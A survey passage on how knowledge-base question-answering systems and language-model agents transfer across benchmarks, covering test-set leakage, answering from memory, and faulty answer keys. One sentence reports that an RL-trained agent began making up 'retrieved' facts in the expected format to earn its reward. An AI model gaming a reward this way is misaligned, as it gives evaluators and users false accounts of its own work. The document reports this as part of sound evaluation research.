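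Training on the target dataset also tends to bring rankings back into agreement. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that human-written benchmarks ranked 20 modelling approaches similarly, even when their passages and questions were very different. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after equal fine-tuning on each benchmark. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ordered 88% of model pairs the same way, up from 76%. Similarly, RnG-KBQA leads Ranking again when both are trained on WebQSP. A leaderboard may therefore be more useful for choosing a method to train on one's own questions than for choosing a trained system to use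 unchanged.

### Tests on newer models

Large language models can make test-set overuse more direct, because test questions and their answers can end up in the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied Miller and colleagues' approach to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by having people write 1,205 new problems of matching difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

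*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports much worse cases. The study gave four base models (models without later training as assistants) a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. In these continuations, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test problems with their solutions. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. On DROP, a reading benchmark, all four models reproduced only 2% to 3% of the items, although this method may miss questions that were in a model's training data but that it could not reproduce in full.

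The same study found signs of narrow learning in coding agents. After small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, though the changed tasks may be somewhat harder. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested rewording on six benchmarks and also found lower scores, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

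*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the SQuAD experiment for reading comprehension. It keeps the questions and replaces the passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. BERT and similar models fine-tuned on SQuAD lost less than 2% of their F1. GPT-4o lost 6% to 8%, but on questions selected because the smaller models had failed them, which exaggerates the effect.

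In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers measured how closely each edited passage resembled the Wikipedia text in a model's training data. They left out questions that the model could answer without the passage. On yes/no questions from BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 71.1% right when the passage was very close to the training text and 12.5% when it was least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable. The eight models had at most 13 billion parameters because the method requires public training data. The result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

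## Large language models: transfer between benchmarks and answers from memory

The older systems had to be trained on a benchmark before they could answer questions, so it was always clear which benchmark they were transferring from. The source is less clear for large language models, because a developer can fine-tune a model on a benchmark, show it a few of the benchmark's questions in the prompt, or give it only instructions. A model that gets only instructions has no source benchmark, so only its target drop can be measured.

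The model may also answer from memory. Language models learn many facts from their training text, and most can give Barack Obama's birthplace without a KB. In such cases, a correct answer doesn't show that the system can find the right entity and relation in the KB.

GrailQA's three levels also mean less for prompted models. A prompted model has seen at most a few of GrailQA's training questions, so the i.i.d. questions are hardly more familiar to it than the others. GLM-5 did better on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, and *GAPD* also lists three systems from 2023 and 2024 that prompt OpenAI models and scored 0.6 to 1.8 F1 points higher on the zero-shot questions.

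### Training on three benchmarks and testing on a fourth

Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*, fine-tuned small language models on three of four Wikidata benchmarks (QALD-10, LC-QuAD 2.0, RuBQ 2.0 and PAT) and tested them on the fourth, holding out each in turn. RuBQ 2.0 began as a Russian benchmark and consists mostly of one-relation questions. PAT's questions concern current facts, such as who holds an office now, so their answers change over time.

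The system works in three steps:

1. An existing entity linker, ReFinED, finds the entities in the question.
2. A search index proposes some of Wikidata's roughly 12,000 relations, and a larger language model picks the relevant ones.
3. A version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, reads the question and the candidates and writes a SPARQL query.

Only the model in the third step trains on the benchmarks. The table shows F1 for the whole system with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

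| Tested on | Its own training questions | Trained on its own questions | Trained on the other three | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-10 | 402 | 27.6 | 29.4 | −1.8 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 17,864 | 30.3 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| RuBQ 2.0 | 1,920 | 43.2 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| PAT | 4,795 | 38.9 | 12.5 | 26.4 |

Alekseev and colleagues also tested the model with the correct entities and relations supplied. They present those scores in charts and describe the gap to fine-tuning as relatively small, with the largest gap on LC-QuAD 2.0. For the whole system, they name LC-QuAD 2.0 as one of two benchmarks on which transfer came close to fine-tuning. The scores in the table don't support this well, because transfer scored 9.5 points lower on that benchmark, a loss of almost a third of the fine-tuned score.

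QALD-10 was the only benchmark on which the system did as well without training on the benchmark's own questions. It has just 402 training questions, while the other three benchmarks supply over 24,000. LC-QuAD 2.0 has more than twice as many training questions as the others combined, so the smaller replacement set could explain the loss there. Size can't explain the losses on RuBQ and PAT, because their replacement training sets were 12 and 4 times as large as the originals.

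RuBQ and PAT had smaller gaps than LC-QuAD 2.0 when the model received correct entities and relations, but larger gaps when some candidates were wrong. Training on questions from RuBQ or PAT may therefore mainly teach the model which candidates to trust. This would matter most on PAT, where the second step was least accurate. Its best F1 for choosing relations was 43.5 on PAT and at least 58 on the other benchmarks. A model trained on PAT could learn which relations its questions tend to need and so make up for a poor list of candidates.

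PAT's scores warrant some caution. Even the system trained on PAT found the full set of answers for only 0.2% of the questions, so almost all of its F1 comes from partly correct answers.

### Agents that explore the knowledge base

Many newer systems are agents. An agent is a language model that takes one action at a time, such as looking up an entity's relations, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes attempts like the more successful ones more likely.

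The design removes one old obstacle to transfer, because the agent doesn't have to reproduce the names of relations from memory. In *KBQA-R1* (2025), for example, the agent proposes a relation in its own words, and the system compares it with the relations that the current entity has. If one is very similar, the system follows it. If the closest match is fair, the system follows it but also shows the agent some alternatives. If the match is poor, the system rejects the step and lists the available relations. The agent can still learn patterns specific to a benchmark, because the first stage of its training uses steps taken from the benchmark's correct queries.

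Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such an agent transfers. Their agent, KG-R1, is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with four actions. It can list the relations leading into or out of an entity and follow a relation in either direction. It has five turns per question. The reward depends on whether each step is valid, whether the final answer is correct, and whether a correct answer appeared among the retrieved facts.

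They trained one version on WebQSP and another on ComplexWebQuestions, then tested both without further training on SimpleQuestions, GrailQA and two Wikidata benchmarks. T-REx, one of the last two, consists of simple questions made from Wikidata facts. The scores below are Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's answer is in the answer key. PoG (Plan-on-Graph) is an agent that relies on prompting alone.

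| | SimpleQuestions | GrailQA | T-REx | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without a KB | 10.3 | 8.1 | 22.8 | 17.4 |
| RoG with Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| PoG with Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 46.1 |
| KG-R1, trained on ComplexWebQuestions | 57.3 | 64.8 | 80.1 | 34.7 |
| KG-R1, trained on WebQSP | 69.2 | 68.6 | 83.4 | 42.0 |

RoG transferred as badly as any older system. It scored 79.9 on WebQSP, which it was trained on, and 13.0 on SimpleQuestions, barely more than the language model scored without a KB. RoG predicts relations before looking up which ones the entity has, whereas KG-R1 looks them up first. KG-R1 trained on WebQSP scored 82.8 there and 69.2 on SimpleQuestions, while the four systems that Han and colleagues transferred from WebQSP to SimpleQuestions scored between 16 and 38 on the latter.

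Part of that improvement comes from an easier test. For each question, Lin and colleagues gave KG-R1 a small extract of the KB, built outwards from the correct entities and answers, so the agent never had to search all of Freebase and the answer was always close by. They also scored answers instead of labels and used samples of 1,000 questions from SimpleQuestions and GrailQA.

It is also unclear how much of the skill came from training on WebQSP. PoG did about as well with no training on any benchmark, although it used a larger model. Lin and colleagues report an average of 77.5 for KG-R1 and 72.3 for PoG, but over two thirds of the questions in that average come from T-REx, where KG-R1 is strongest. Weighting the four benchmarks equally gives 65.8 for KG-R1 and 64.5 for PoG. With a 235-billion-parameter model, PoG reaches 69.3.

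The version trained on ComplexWebQuestions had eight times as many training questions as the other but scored 3 to 12 points lower on all four benchmarks. The gap was widest on SimpleQuestions, perhaps because an agent trained on long questions takes unnecessary steps on short ones.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, FoG, on Wikidata and tested it on WebQSP with a different knowledge base, Freebase. Its Hits@1 was 77.2, compared with 82.8 for KG-R1 and 85.7 for RoG, both of which had trained on WebQSP. FoG's score may overstate its transfer to new questions, because it may have seen many of WebQSP's questions before. Its training data mixed generated questions with benchmark questions, apparently including those of WikiWebQuestions, which is WebQSP adapted to Wikidata. If so, only the knowledge base and its relations were new to FoG.

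Another of their experiments is better evidence about new questions. An agent fine-tuned only on 6,588 generated questions had an F1 of 57.8 on WikiWebQuestions, compared with 53.6 for one fine-tuned only on the same number of existing benchmark questions. The agent trained on generated questions also scored 2 to 3 points higher on QALD-10 and on GTSQA, the benchmark of Cattaneo and colleagues. GAIN's generated questions, by contrast, had barely helped on WebQSP. An agent probably gains more from generated questions because it needs to learn how to explore, and can match a question's wording to the relations it finds while exploring.

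### How much transfer depends on names

If agents transfer well because they can read the names of relations, they should do worse when those names are removed. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniRel*, though on a different task. Their system receives two or more entities and returns a small set of facts that connects them, such as the marriage and family ties between Meghan Markle and Elizabeth II. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on DBpedia500, an extract of DBpedia, and tested them on other KBs. In one version of the test, they replaced every entity and relation name with a random identifier such as ENT1 or REL1.

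The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the returned facts connected the two entities. Freebase13 and YAGO3-10 are extracts of larger KBs.

| Tested on | Model | Trained on that KB | Trained on DBpedia500 | Trained on DBpedia500, names replaced in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase13 | Qwen2.5-14B | 97.2 | 94.0 | 84.0 |
| Freebase13 | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| MetaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 78.0 | 60.8 |
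| MetaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| YAGO3-10 | Qwen2.5-14B | 89.8 | 80.6 | 48.2 |
| YAGO3-10 | Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 83.0 | 62.2 |

The target drop averaged 10 points across the study's five models and these three KBs. When the names were replaced, the three Qwen models lost another 9 to 33 points and the larger Llama model lost 4 to 21, but the smaller Llama model lost almost nothing. Tang and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely more on the meaning of names and Llama models more on the structure of the graph.

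Some of what carried over was simply the correct output format. Before training, the Llama models connected the entities in at most 1% of cases, and their average reward was close to the reward for wrongly formatted output. Training on any KB would have fixed that. The task also leaves out most of what makes question answering hard to transfer, since the system doesn't have to work out which relation a question is about.

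### Notes about unanswerable questions

WebQSP's makers left out the questions that Freebase could not answer, so a high score there doesn't show that a system can recognize one. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, studied whether agents can learn this from experience. Their agents search Wikipedia, and four existing methods turn past attempts into written notes that the agent can consult later. (This is what "agent memory" means here. It is separate from the facts a model learned in training.)

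They built the notes from 200 questions in one of two benchmarks, KUQ or UAQFact, and tested the agents on 400 questions from the same benchmark or another. Half of the test questions had no answer, for example because they assumed something false. The score is 0.7 times the accuracy on answerable questions plus 0.3 times the share of unanswerable questions on which the agent declined to answer or asked for clarification. The table averages their results over the four methods.

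| Tested on | Model | No notes | Notes from the same benchmark | Notes from the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| KUQ | Qwen3-235B | 42.0 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| UAQFact | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| UAQFact | Qwen3-235B | 62.8 | 61.8 | 62.0 |

Notes from the same benchmark clearly helped in only one of the four cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 on KUQ, so there was usually little benefit to transfer. Notes from the other benchmark also helped only in that case, where the UAQFact notes preserved more than half of the improvement.

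Tan and colleagues also gave each model the other's notes and concluded that changing the benchmark is a bigger obstacle than changing the model. On KUQ, this holds for Qwen3-235B, which lost 1.8 points with notes from the other benchmark and gained 0.8 with notes from the other model. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 2 points with either set of notes.

The notes passed on mostly general caution. With notes from UAQFact, DeepSeek-V3.2 responded acceptably to between 25% and 31% of KUQ's unanswerable questions, up from 19.5%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed. A fixed hint written by people raised the share of acceptable responses to 60.7% but lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 44.7%.

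### Answering without the knowledge base

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on FreebaseQA's questions without giving it access to Freebase. It answered 90.39% of them correctly by exact match. BuboQA, the best of the four systems that Han and colleagues trained on FreebaseQA, had found the labelled entity and relation for 38% of the dataset's single-fact questions. The two figures use different metrics and question sets, but the benchmark was plainly much easier for a model that could recall facts than for systems that had to find them in Freebase.

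Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score to the simplicity of the questions. The source of the questions probably matters too, since trivia appears on many web pages, sometimes as a quiz.

The best way to judge how much a KB contributes is to run the same model with and without it. The first three rows of the table come from Sun and colleagues, who used PoG to connect the model to Wikidata. The last four come from Alekseev and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write a query from a few examples and a list of candidate entities and relations.

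| Benchmark | Model | Metric | Without a KB | With a KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | GPT-4o-mini | Hits@1 | 68.1 | 71.9 |
| QALD-10 | GPT-4o-mini | Hits@1 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| GTSQA | GPT-4o-mini | Hits@1 | 16.5 | 39.3 |
| QALD-10 | GPT-4o | F1 | 37.3 | 33.8 |
| RuBQ 2.0 | GPT-4o | F1 | 77.0 | 38.3 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | GPT-4o | F1 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| PAT | GPT-4o | F1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |

On WikiWebQuestions, access to Wikidata added less than 4 points of Hits@1. The questions are ones people type into Google about famous people and places, and a language model already stores many facts about those. Wikidata helped more with producing complete lists of answers, and F1 rose from 40.3 to 57.3.

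On RuBQ, GPT-4o scored twice as high answering from memory as writing queries. The entity linker had an F1 of only 57.2 there, and an error at that step usually ruins the query. GPT-4o did badly from memory on PAT, where its knowledge may be out of date, and on LC-QuAD 2.0. Alekseev and colleagues attribute its good results from memory to the share of simple questions. This fits RuBQ, where 10% of the questions need more than one relation, but not QALD-10, where 58% do.

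Scores without a knowledge base vary a lot with the prompt and the scoring method. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B answered 21.4% of WebQSP questions correctly from memory, while Sun and colleagues report 44.4% for the same model on WikiWebQuestions, whose questions come from WebQSP. Small differences between scores with and without a knowledge base are therefore weak evidence about whether the knowledge base helps.

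### Supplying the relevant facts

Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k after an audit of older benchmarks. Each of its 10,787 questions comes with the few Wikidata facts needed to answer it, so the benchmark can be used to estimate how much a system's score drops when it doesn't find the right facts. To make a question, a program starts from an entity on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collects some neighbouring facts. GPT-4.1 then checks whether these facts can support a question that needs at least two steps. If they can't, it selects which entities to explore next. Once they can, it writes the question, the answer and a query, and the program keeps the question only if the query returns that answer.

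The table shows accuracy on the 1,079 test questions. When an answer did not match the reference answer word for word, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two meant the same thing.

| Language model | Alone | With a retrieval system | With the relevant facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.3 | 27.3 (RoG) | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 60.2 (PoG) | 84.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | not tested | not tested |

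The supplied facts raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 30.7 points. PoG, which had to find the facts itself, raised it by 6.0. LLaMA2-7B, a far weaker model, did better with the facts than GPT-4.1 did without them. Finding the right facts was therefore the main difficulty for these systems, and they mostly failed at it. The test with supplied facts is very easy in one respect, since the model gets only the facts it needs and they usually include the answer.

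PoG scores 60.2 using GPT-4o with Wikidata, but GPT-4o scores 54.2 without Wikidata, so most of PoG's score may reflect what GPT-4o learned in training rather than how well PoG uses Wikidata. A high score from a system built on a large language model measures a mixture of recall, search and reading, and, if the model was fine-tuned on the benchmark, familiarity with the benchmark's conventions. The mixture depends on the questions. KGQAGen-10k favours recall because it starts from well-known topics, whereas recall would hardly help with questions about a company's private database.

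Subtracting the model's score without a KB from the system's score with one gives a better idea of what the KB contributes, but the difference can't be large when the model already scores high alone. On FreebaseQA, a perfect system built on GPT-4o would score only 9.6 points higher than GPT-4o alone. The difference also leaves out questions where the system looked up the right fact but the model could have answered from memory.

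### Correct answers that the agent never found

An agent's record of its searches allows a more direct check. Lin and colleagues report how often a correct answer appeared anywhere in the facts that KG-R1 retrieved. On WebQSP, one appeared for 77.5% of questions, but the agent answered 82.8% correctly. On ComplexWebQuestions, the figures were 52.1% and 65.3%. Unless the two measures match names differently, the agent correctly answered at least 5% of WebQSP's questions and 13% of ComplexWebQuestions' without retrieving the answer from the KB. These are minimums because an agent can also retrieve a correct answer and still answer incorrectly.

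When Lin and colleagues stopped rewarding KG-R1 for retrieving a correct answer, its retrieval rate on WebQSP fell by 12 points, but its score fell by only 4. With another training algorithm, the agent began to make up "retrieved" facts in the expected format to earn the reward.

Sun and colleagues found the same problem in PoG, where at least 9% of the correct answers on GTSQA never appeared in anything the agent had retrieved. They designed FoG to reduce it. Each of FoG's generated training questions comes with the facts that support its answer, and the agent earns a reward the first time it retrieves each fact. On GTSQA, this reward raised the share of supporting facts that FoG retrieved from 51.4% to 58.6%, and its Hits@1 from 47.0 to 50.5.

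A model's score may drop only slightly on a new benchmark because it can answer from memory, even if its skill at searching the KB has not carried over. Recall is unlikely to be the main reason for KG-R1's performance on SimpleQuestions, because a larger model from the same family answered only 10% of the questions from memory. For an agent built on GPT-4o, a good score on another benchmark about famous people would be much weaker evidence that its search skill had carried over.

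Looking facts up also makes some errors easier to catch. Alekseev and colleagues rejected a query if none of its relations belonged to any of its entities, or if running it produced an error or no answer. This caught between 61% and 85% of the wrong queries, depending on the benchmark. They also asked GPT-4o to answer directly and to decline if it could not. This caught between 0% and 30% of its errors, with the lowest figure on RuBQ, where answering from memory had worked best.

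## Errors in the answer keys and what they do to transfer scores

A score measures agreement with an answer key, and the keys of these benchmarks contain mistakes. In the 2025 paper that introduced KGQAGen-10k, Zhang and colleagues checked samples from 16 older datasets and judged only about half the answers in WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions to be correct. A system can therefore lose points on a new dataset for giving correct answers, and those losses are not failures to transfer. How much of a drop in score they explain depends on the kind of mistakes in the key and on whether training on a benchmark teaches a system to repeat them.

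### The 2025 audit

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random test questions from WebQSP, 300 from ComplexWebQuestions and 60 from each of the other datasets. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each question independently, then discussed any disagreements. They checked whether the answer in the key was true, whether the question was clear and suitable, and whether the query, if there was one, matched the question. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which are not in the paper.

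| Benchmark | Questions checked | Judged correct | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.7% | 91–100% |
| GraphQuestions | 60 | 70.0% | 57–80% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% | 42–62% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% | 20–43% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% | 12–32% |

For GrailQA, the annotators accepted 18 of 60 answers, so the share of acceptable answers in the whole test set could plausibly be from 20% to 43%. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for possible errors in the annotators' judgement. The paper also contains small inconsistencies. It reports a figure of 98.7%, which no whole number of answers out of 60 can produce, and its figure for MetaQA is 20% in the table but 25% in the text.

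The audit found several kinds of fault:

- **Wrong:** For "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?", WebQSP's key has 1984, the year of his debut. He returned in 1995.
- **Outdated:** For "Who is the president of Peru now?", WebQSP's key has Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.
- **Incomplete:** For "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?", GrailQA's key has only *Darwinius masillae*, though many other fossils date from that period.
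- **Ambiguous:** "What does George Wilson do for a living?", from WebQSP, could be about a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip character or one of several athletes.

It isn't entirely clear which faults led the annotators to mark an answer incorrect. They criticized many FreebaseQA questions as too easy but accepted nearly all the answers, so they evidently didn't mark an answer incorrect because its question was easy. They may have done so when the question was ambiguous, in which case the share of false answers is lower than it appears from the table.

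### Why other checks found far fewer errors

Gu and colleagues had reviewed GrailQA themselves and put its overall error rate at 5.6%. They checked whether each question meant the same as its query, but did not check the answers against real-world facts. The Eocene question would probably pass, since its query presumably asks for specimens from the Eocene. Its key is incomplete because it contains only what Freebase lists, and Freebase lists too few specimens. Both error rates can be roughly right because they measure different things.

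Some questions would fail either check. For "The 1912–13 Scottish Cup season is part of what sports league championship?", the answer in GrailQA's key is the 1913 Scottish Cup Final, but the final was part of the season. Gu and colleagues found that most of the mismatches in their plain questions came from reversing a relation in this way.

GraphQuestions did much better than GrailQA in the same audit, although both consist of generated queries that people put into words. The difference in criteria doesn't explain this gap. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have tested, is that Freebase's facts about obscure entities are less complete. GrailQA deliberately includes such entities, while GraphQuestions excludes queries about entities that rarely appear on the web.

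FreebaseQA shows the opposite pattern. Han and colleagues removed questions that needed more than one fact, then compared 100 validation questions from each of their four datasets with the single fact that served as each question's label.

| | Free917 | WebQSP | SimpleQuestions | FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question does not fit the labelled fact | 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Several labels are equally good | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
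| Other problem | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No problem | 97 | 88 | 85 | 46 |

Of the 40 unfaithful questions in FreebaseQA, 13 could not be answered from the Freebase extract, 15 needed more than one fact, and 12 had a wrong label. For "What is the highest volcano in Africa?", the labelled fact is only that Africa contains the volcano, not that the volcano is the highest there. The answer can still be right because it came from a trivia collection, not from Freebase. The 2025 audit mainly checked answers, so 98.7% of them could pass even if many labels were wrong.

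Audits of benchmarks for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for relational databases, disagree just as widely. *SALUS* (2026) cites two audits of the BIRD benchmark's development set. One found errors in 6.9% of the questions and the other in 50.1%.

Which error rate matters for transfer depends on how the study scores its systems. Han and colleagues scored the predicted entity and relation, so whether Humala is still president doesn't affect their results, and their own check gives the relevant error rate. F1 compares answers, but if the key comes from running a query on Freebase, a system that runs an equivalent query on the same data gets full marks even when the result is outdated. The 2025 audit is the better guide for a language model that answers from memory.

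### How systems score higher than the share of correct answers

Pangu, a system fine-tuned on WebQSP, had reached an F1 of 79.6 by 2023. If only 52% of the answers in the key are right, Pangu must often have matched answers that the auditors rejected. Suppose it got a perfect score on every accepted answer. Its average F1 on the rejected ones would still have to be

(79.6 − 52) / 0.48 = 57.5

At the top of the confidence interval, with 62% correct, the minimum is about 46%. These are minimums because the calculation assumes a perfect score on the sound questions, which no system achieves. Cattaneo and colleagues list GCR, a system that restricts a language model to paths that exist in the KB, with a correct answer for 92.2% of WebQSP's questions. By the same calculation, GCR matched the key on at least 84% of the rejected questions.

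A model can match a rejected answer without repeating a mistake. If the question is ambiguous, the answer in the key may be one of several reasonable ones. A complete answer also gets some credit when the key is incomplete, especially under GCR's metric, which requires only one of the answers in the key.

One reason for the high scores is that Freebase has not changed since 2015. A system can understand "Who is the president of Peru now?", write a correct query and still get Humala, who was president in 2015. GrailQA suggests that this effect is strong. RnG-KBQA had an F1 of 76.8 on the validation questions when it had to find the entities itself. If only 30% of the answers are right there too, its F1 on the questions whose answers were rejected must have been about 67 or higher. Half of the validation questions come from domains absent from the training data, so the system could not have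 learned the individual mistakes in their answers. Running good queries on the same incomplete, outdated KB is enough to reproduce those mistakes.

When Xu, Liu and colleagues turned WebQSP into WikiWebQuestions (*Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, 2023), they updated its answers. They say the answers to most questions had changed over time, but they give no count. They dropped 9% of the examples, including questions about countries' trade partners, which Wikidata did not record. They also removed the year from questions like "who does Ronaldinho play for now in 2011?", because it contradicts "now".

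Training also teaches a system the benchmark's labelling habits. For "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?", WebQSP's key contains 94 titles. A system that takes "the book" literally and returns only *The Origin of Species* gets an F1 of 2/(1 + 94), or about 0.02, while one that has learned to return everything listed under an author can score close to 1. Learned habits also affect scores when two benchmarks use interchangeable relations, such as "profession" and "notable types", for similar questions.

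### When faulty answers widen a drop

The target drop compares two systems on one test set, so both face the same faulty answers. Let e be the share of questions in benchmark B with a faulty key. For a system trained on benchmark X, let a(X) be its accuracy on the sound questions and r(X) the share of faulty questions on which it matches the key. Its score is

s(X,B) = (1 − e) a(X) + e r(X)

and the target drop from A to B is

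s(B,B) − s(A,B) = (1 − e)[a(B) − a(A)] + e[r(B) − r(A)]

If both systems match the faulty answers equally often, the last term is zero and the drop shrinks, because the faulty answers dilute the real difference between the systems. They can widen the drop only if the B-trained system matches them more often than the A-trained one. Here are two invented cases with e = 0.48, as in the WebQSP audit. All figures are percentages, with the B-trained system first in each pair.

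| | Sound questions | Faulty questions | Overall score | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-trained system is better | 80 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 65.6 and 55.2 | 10.4 |
| B-trained system has learned B's mistakes | 80 and 80 | 75 and 40 | 77.6 and 60.8 | 16.8 |

In the first case, a real difference of 20 points looks like 10. In the second, the systems are equally good on the sound questions, but the scores show an apparent drop of 17 points. So label errors produce a target drop only if training on B also makes the system better at reproducing those errors.

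When both systems query Freebase, labelling habits can still have this effect, but outdated facts mostly can't, because any system that writes the right query gets the same old answer. Outdated facts widen the gap when one system queries Freebase and the other relies on a newer source, such as Wikidata or a language model's memory. They also make a KB seem more useful than it is, because the same model loses points when it names the current officeholder from memory and gains them when it looks up who held the office in 2015.

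Faulty answer keys do not fully explain the drops on WebQSP. When Gu and colleagues moved their Ranking system from GrailQA to WebQSP, the target drop was 24 points in both F1 and EM. EM compares queries, so outdated or incomplete answers cannot have caused the EM drop, although differences in how the two benchmarks write queries could have.

In the other result, the systems that Han and colleagues trained on SimpleQuestions had target drops of 13.0 to 24.8 points on WebQSP. In their check, 10 of 100 WebQSP questions did not fit the labelled fact. These faulty labels would account for only about 10 points even if the WebQSP-trained system had matched all of them and the SimpleQuestions-trained system none. With a sample of 100, the true share of faulty labels could be as high as 17%, but that is still less than the drops for BuboQA and KEQA, and it is very unlikely that any system matched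 every faulty label. Interchangeable relations account for some of the remainder, but they are a separate problem because the label itself is acceptable in those cases.

The source drop is not protected in this way, because it compares scores from two tests. If one answer key has many more errors than the other, the score can fall with no change in skill. Han and colleagues gave little weight to FreebaseQA for this reason.

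A direct test would be to score both systems only on questions that passed an audit. None of these transfer studies did this, and the 2025 audit is too small for such a test. It accepted 52 WebQSP questions, so a score based on them would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

### A complete answer key for one graph can be incomplete for another

Keys can also become faulty when researchers change the knowledge base. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, using PathQuestion, a benchmark whose questions a program generated from small parts of Freebase. Its makers had released two graphs, a filtered one with 3,377 facts and the source graph with 375,444. Hernandez and colleagues replaced the filtered graph with the source graph and kept the questions and key the same.

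For 5,325 of the 7,105 questions, the labelled relations now led to answers that were not in the key. Accuracy against the original key fell substantially, for language models used without further training and for systems trained to navigate the graph. Counting the extra answers as correct recovered only part of the loss. The rest presumably came from the larger graph, which has many more paths that lead to wrong answers. This split is approximate, because an extra answer can fit the labelled relations without being a good answer to the question as worded.

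Similarly, when a system moves from the small extracts used in many studies to a full knowledge base, some of its new "errors" may be correct answers that the benchmark's makers never had a chance to include.

### Checking answers by running queries

Correcting a key by hand takes expertise and often misses errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors in 76 of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, another SQL benchmark. The most common errors came from a limited understanding of the data or its schema. *SALUS* describes an attempt to correct such a benchmark. Of 68 errors in a random sample of 200 questions, 47 remained in the updated release.

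Zhang and colleagues propose generating new questions instead, each with a query so that a program can check the answers, and they made KGQAGen-10k this way. If the query's results on Wikidata differ from GPT-4.1's answers, a smaller model gets up to three attempts to revise the query. If they still differ, the program discards the question.

This produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 passed. Zhang and colleagues judged 96.3% of a sample of 300 correct, using their audit protocol. The answers were also too new for many to have become outdated. When Wikidata changes, anyone can rerun the queries and update the key, which is no longer possible with Freebase.

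Running a query shows that the answer follows from the query and the KB, but not that the query means the same as the question, which Gu and colleagues had checked. If GPT-4.1 makes the same mistake in the answer and the query, the question passes. The revisions add a further risk, because they adjust the query until it returns an answer the model has already chosen.

Cattaneo and colleagues accept the audit's figures for the older benchmarks but criticize KGQAGen-10k, the audit's proposed replacement. They found that 9.4% of its test questions mention their own answer. In 70.8%, the entity from which the program built the question is one of the answers. Zhang and colleagues started the systems that search the KB from that entity, so those systems often started at one of the answers. The scores of PoG and RoG on this benchmark are therefore probably too high.

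For GTSQA, Cattaneo and colleagues also ran a query for each question, but they discarded mismatches instead of revising them. They excluded circular questions and recorded which entities each question names. Two people also rated each of 150 test questions. For 92.7% of the questions, both raters found at most minor problems with clarity, and no question got the worst rating from both on any criterion. The raters compared questions with queries, so the 92.7% can't be compared with the 96.3% for KGQAGen-10k.

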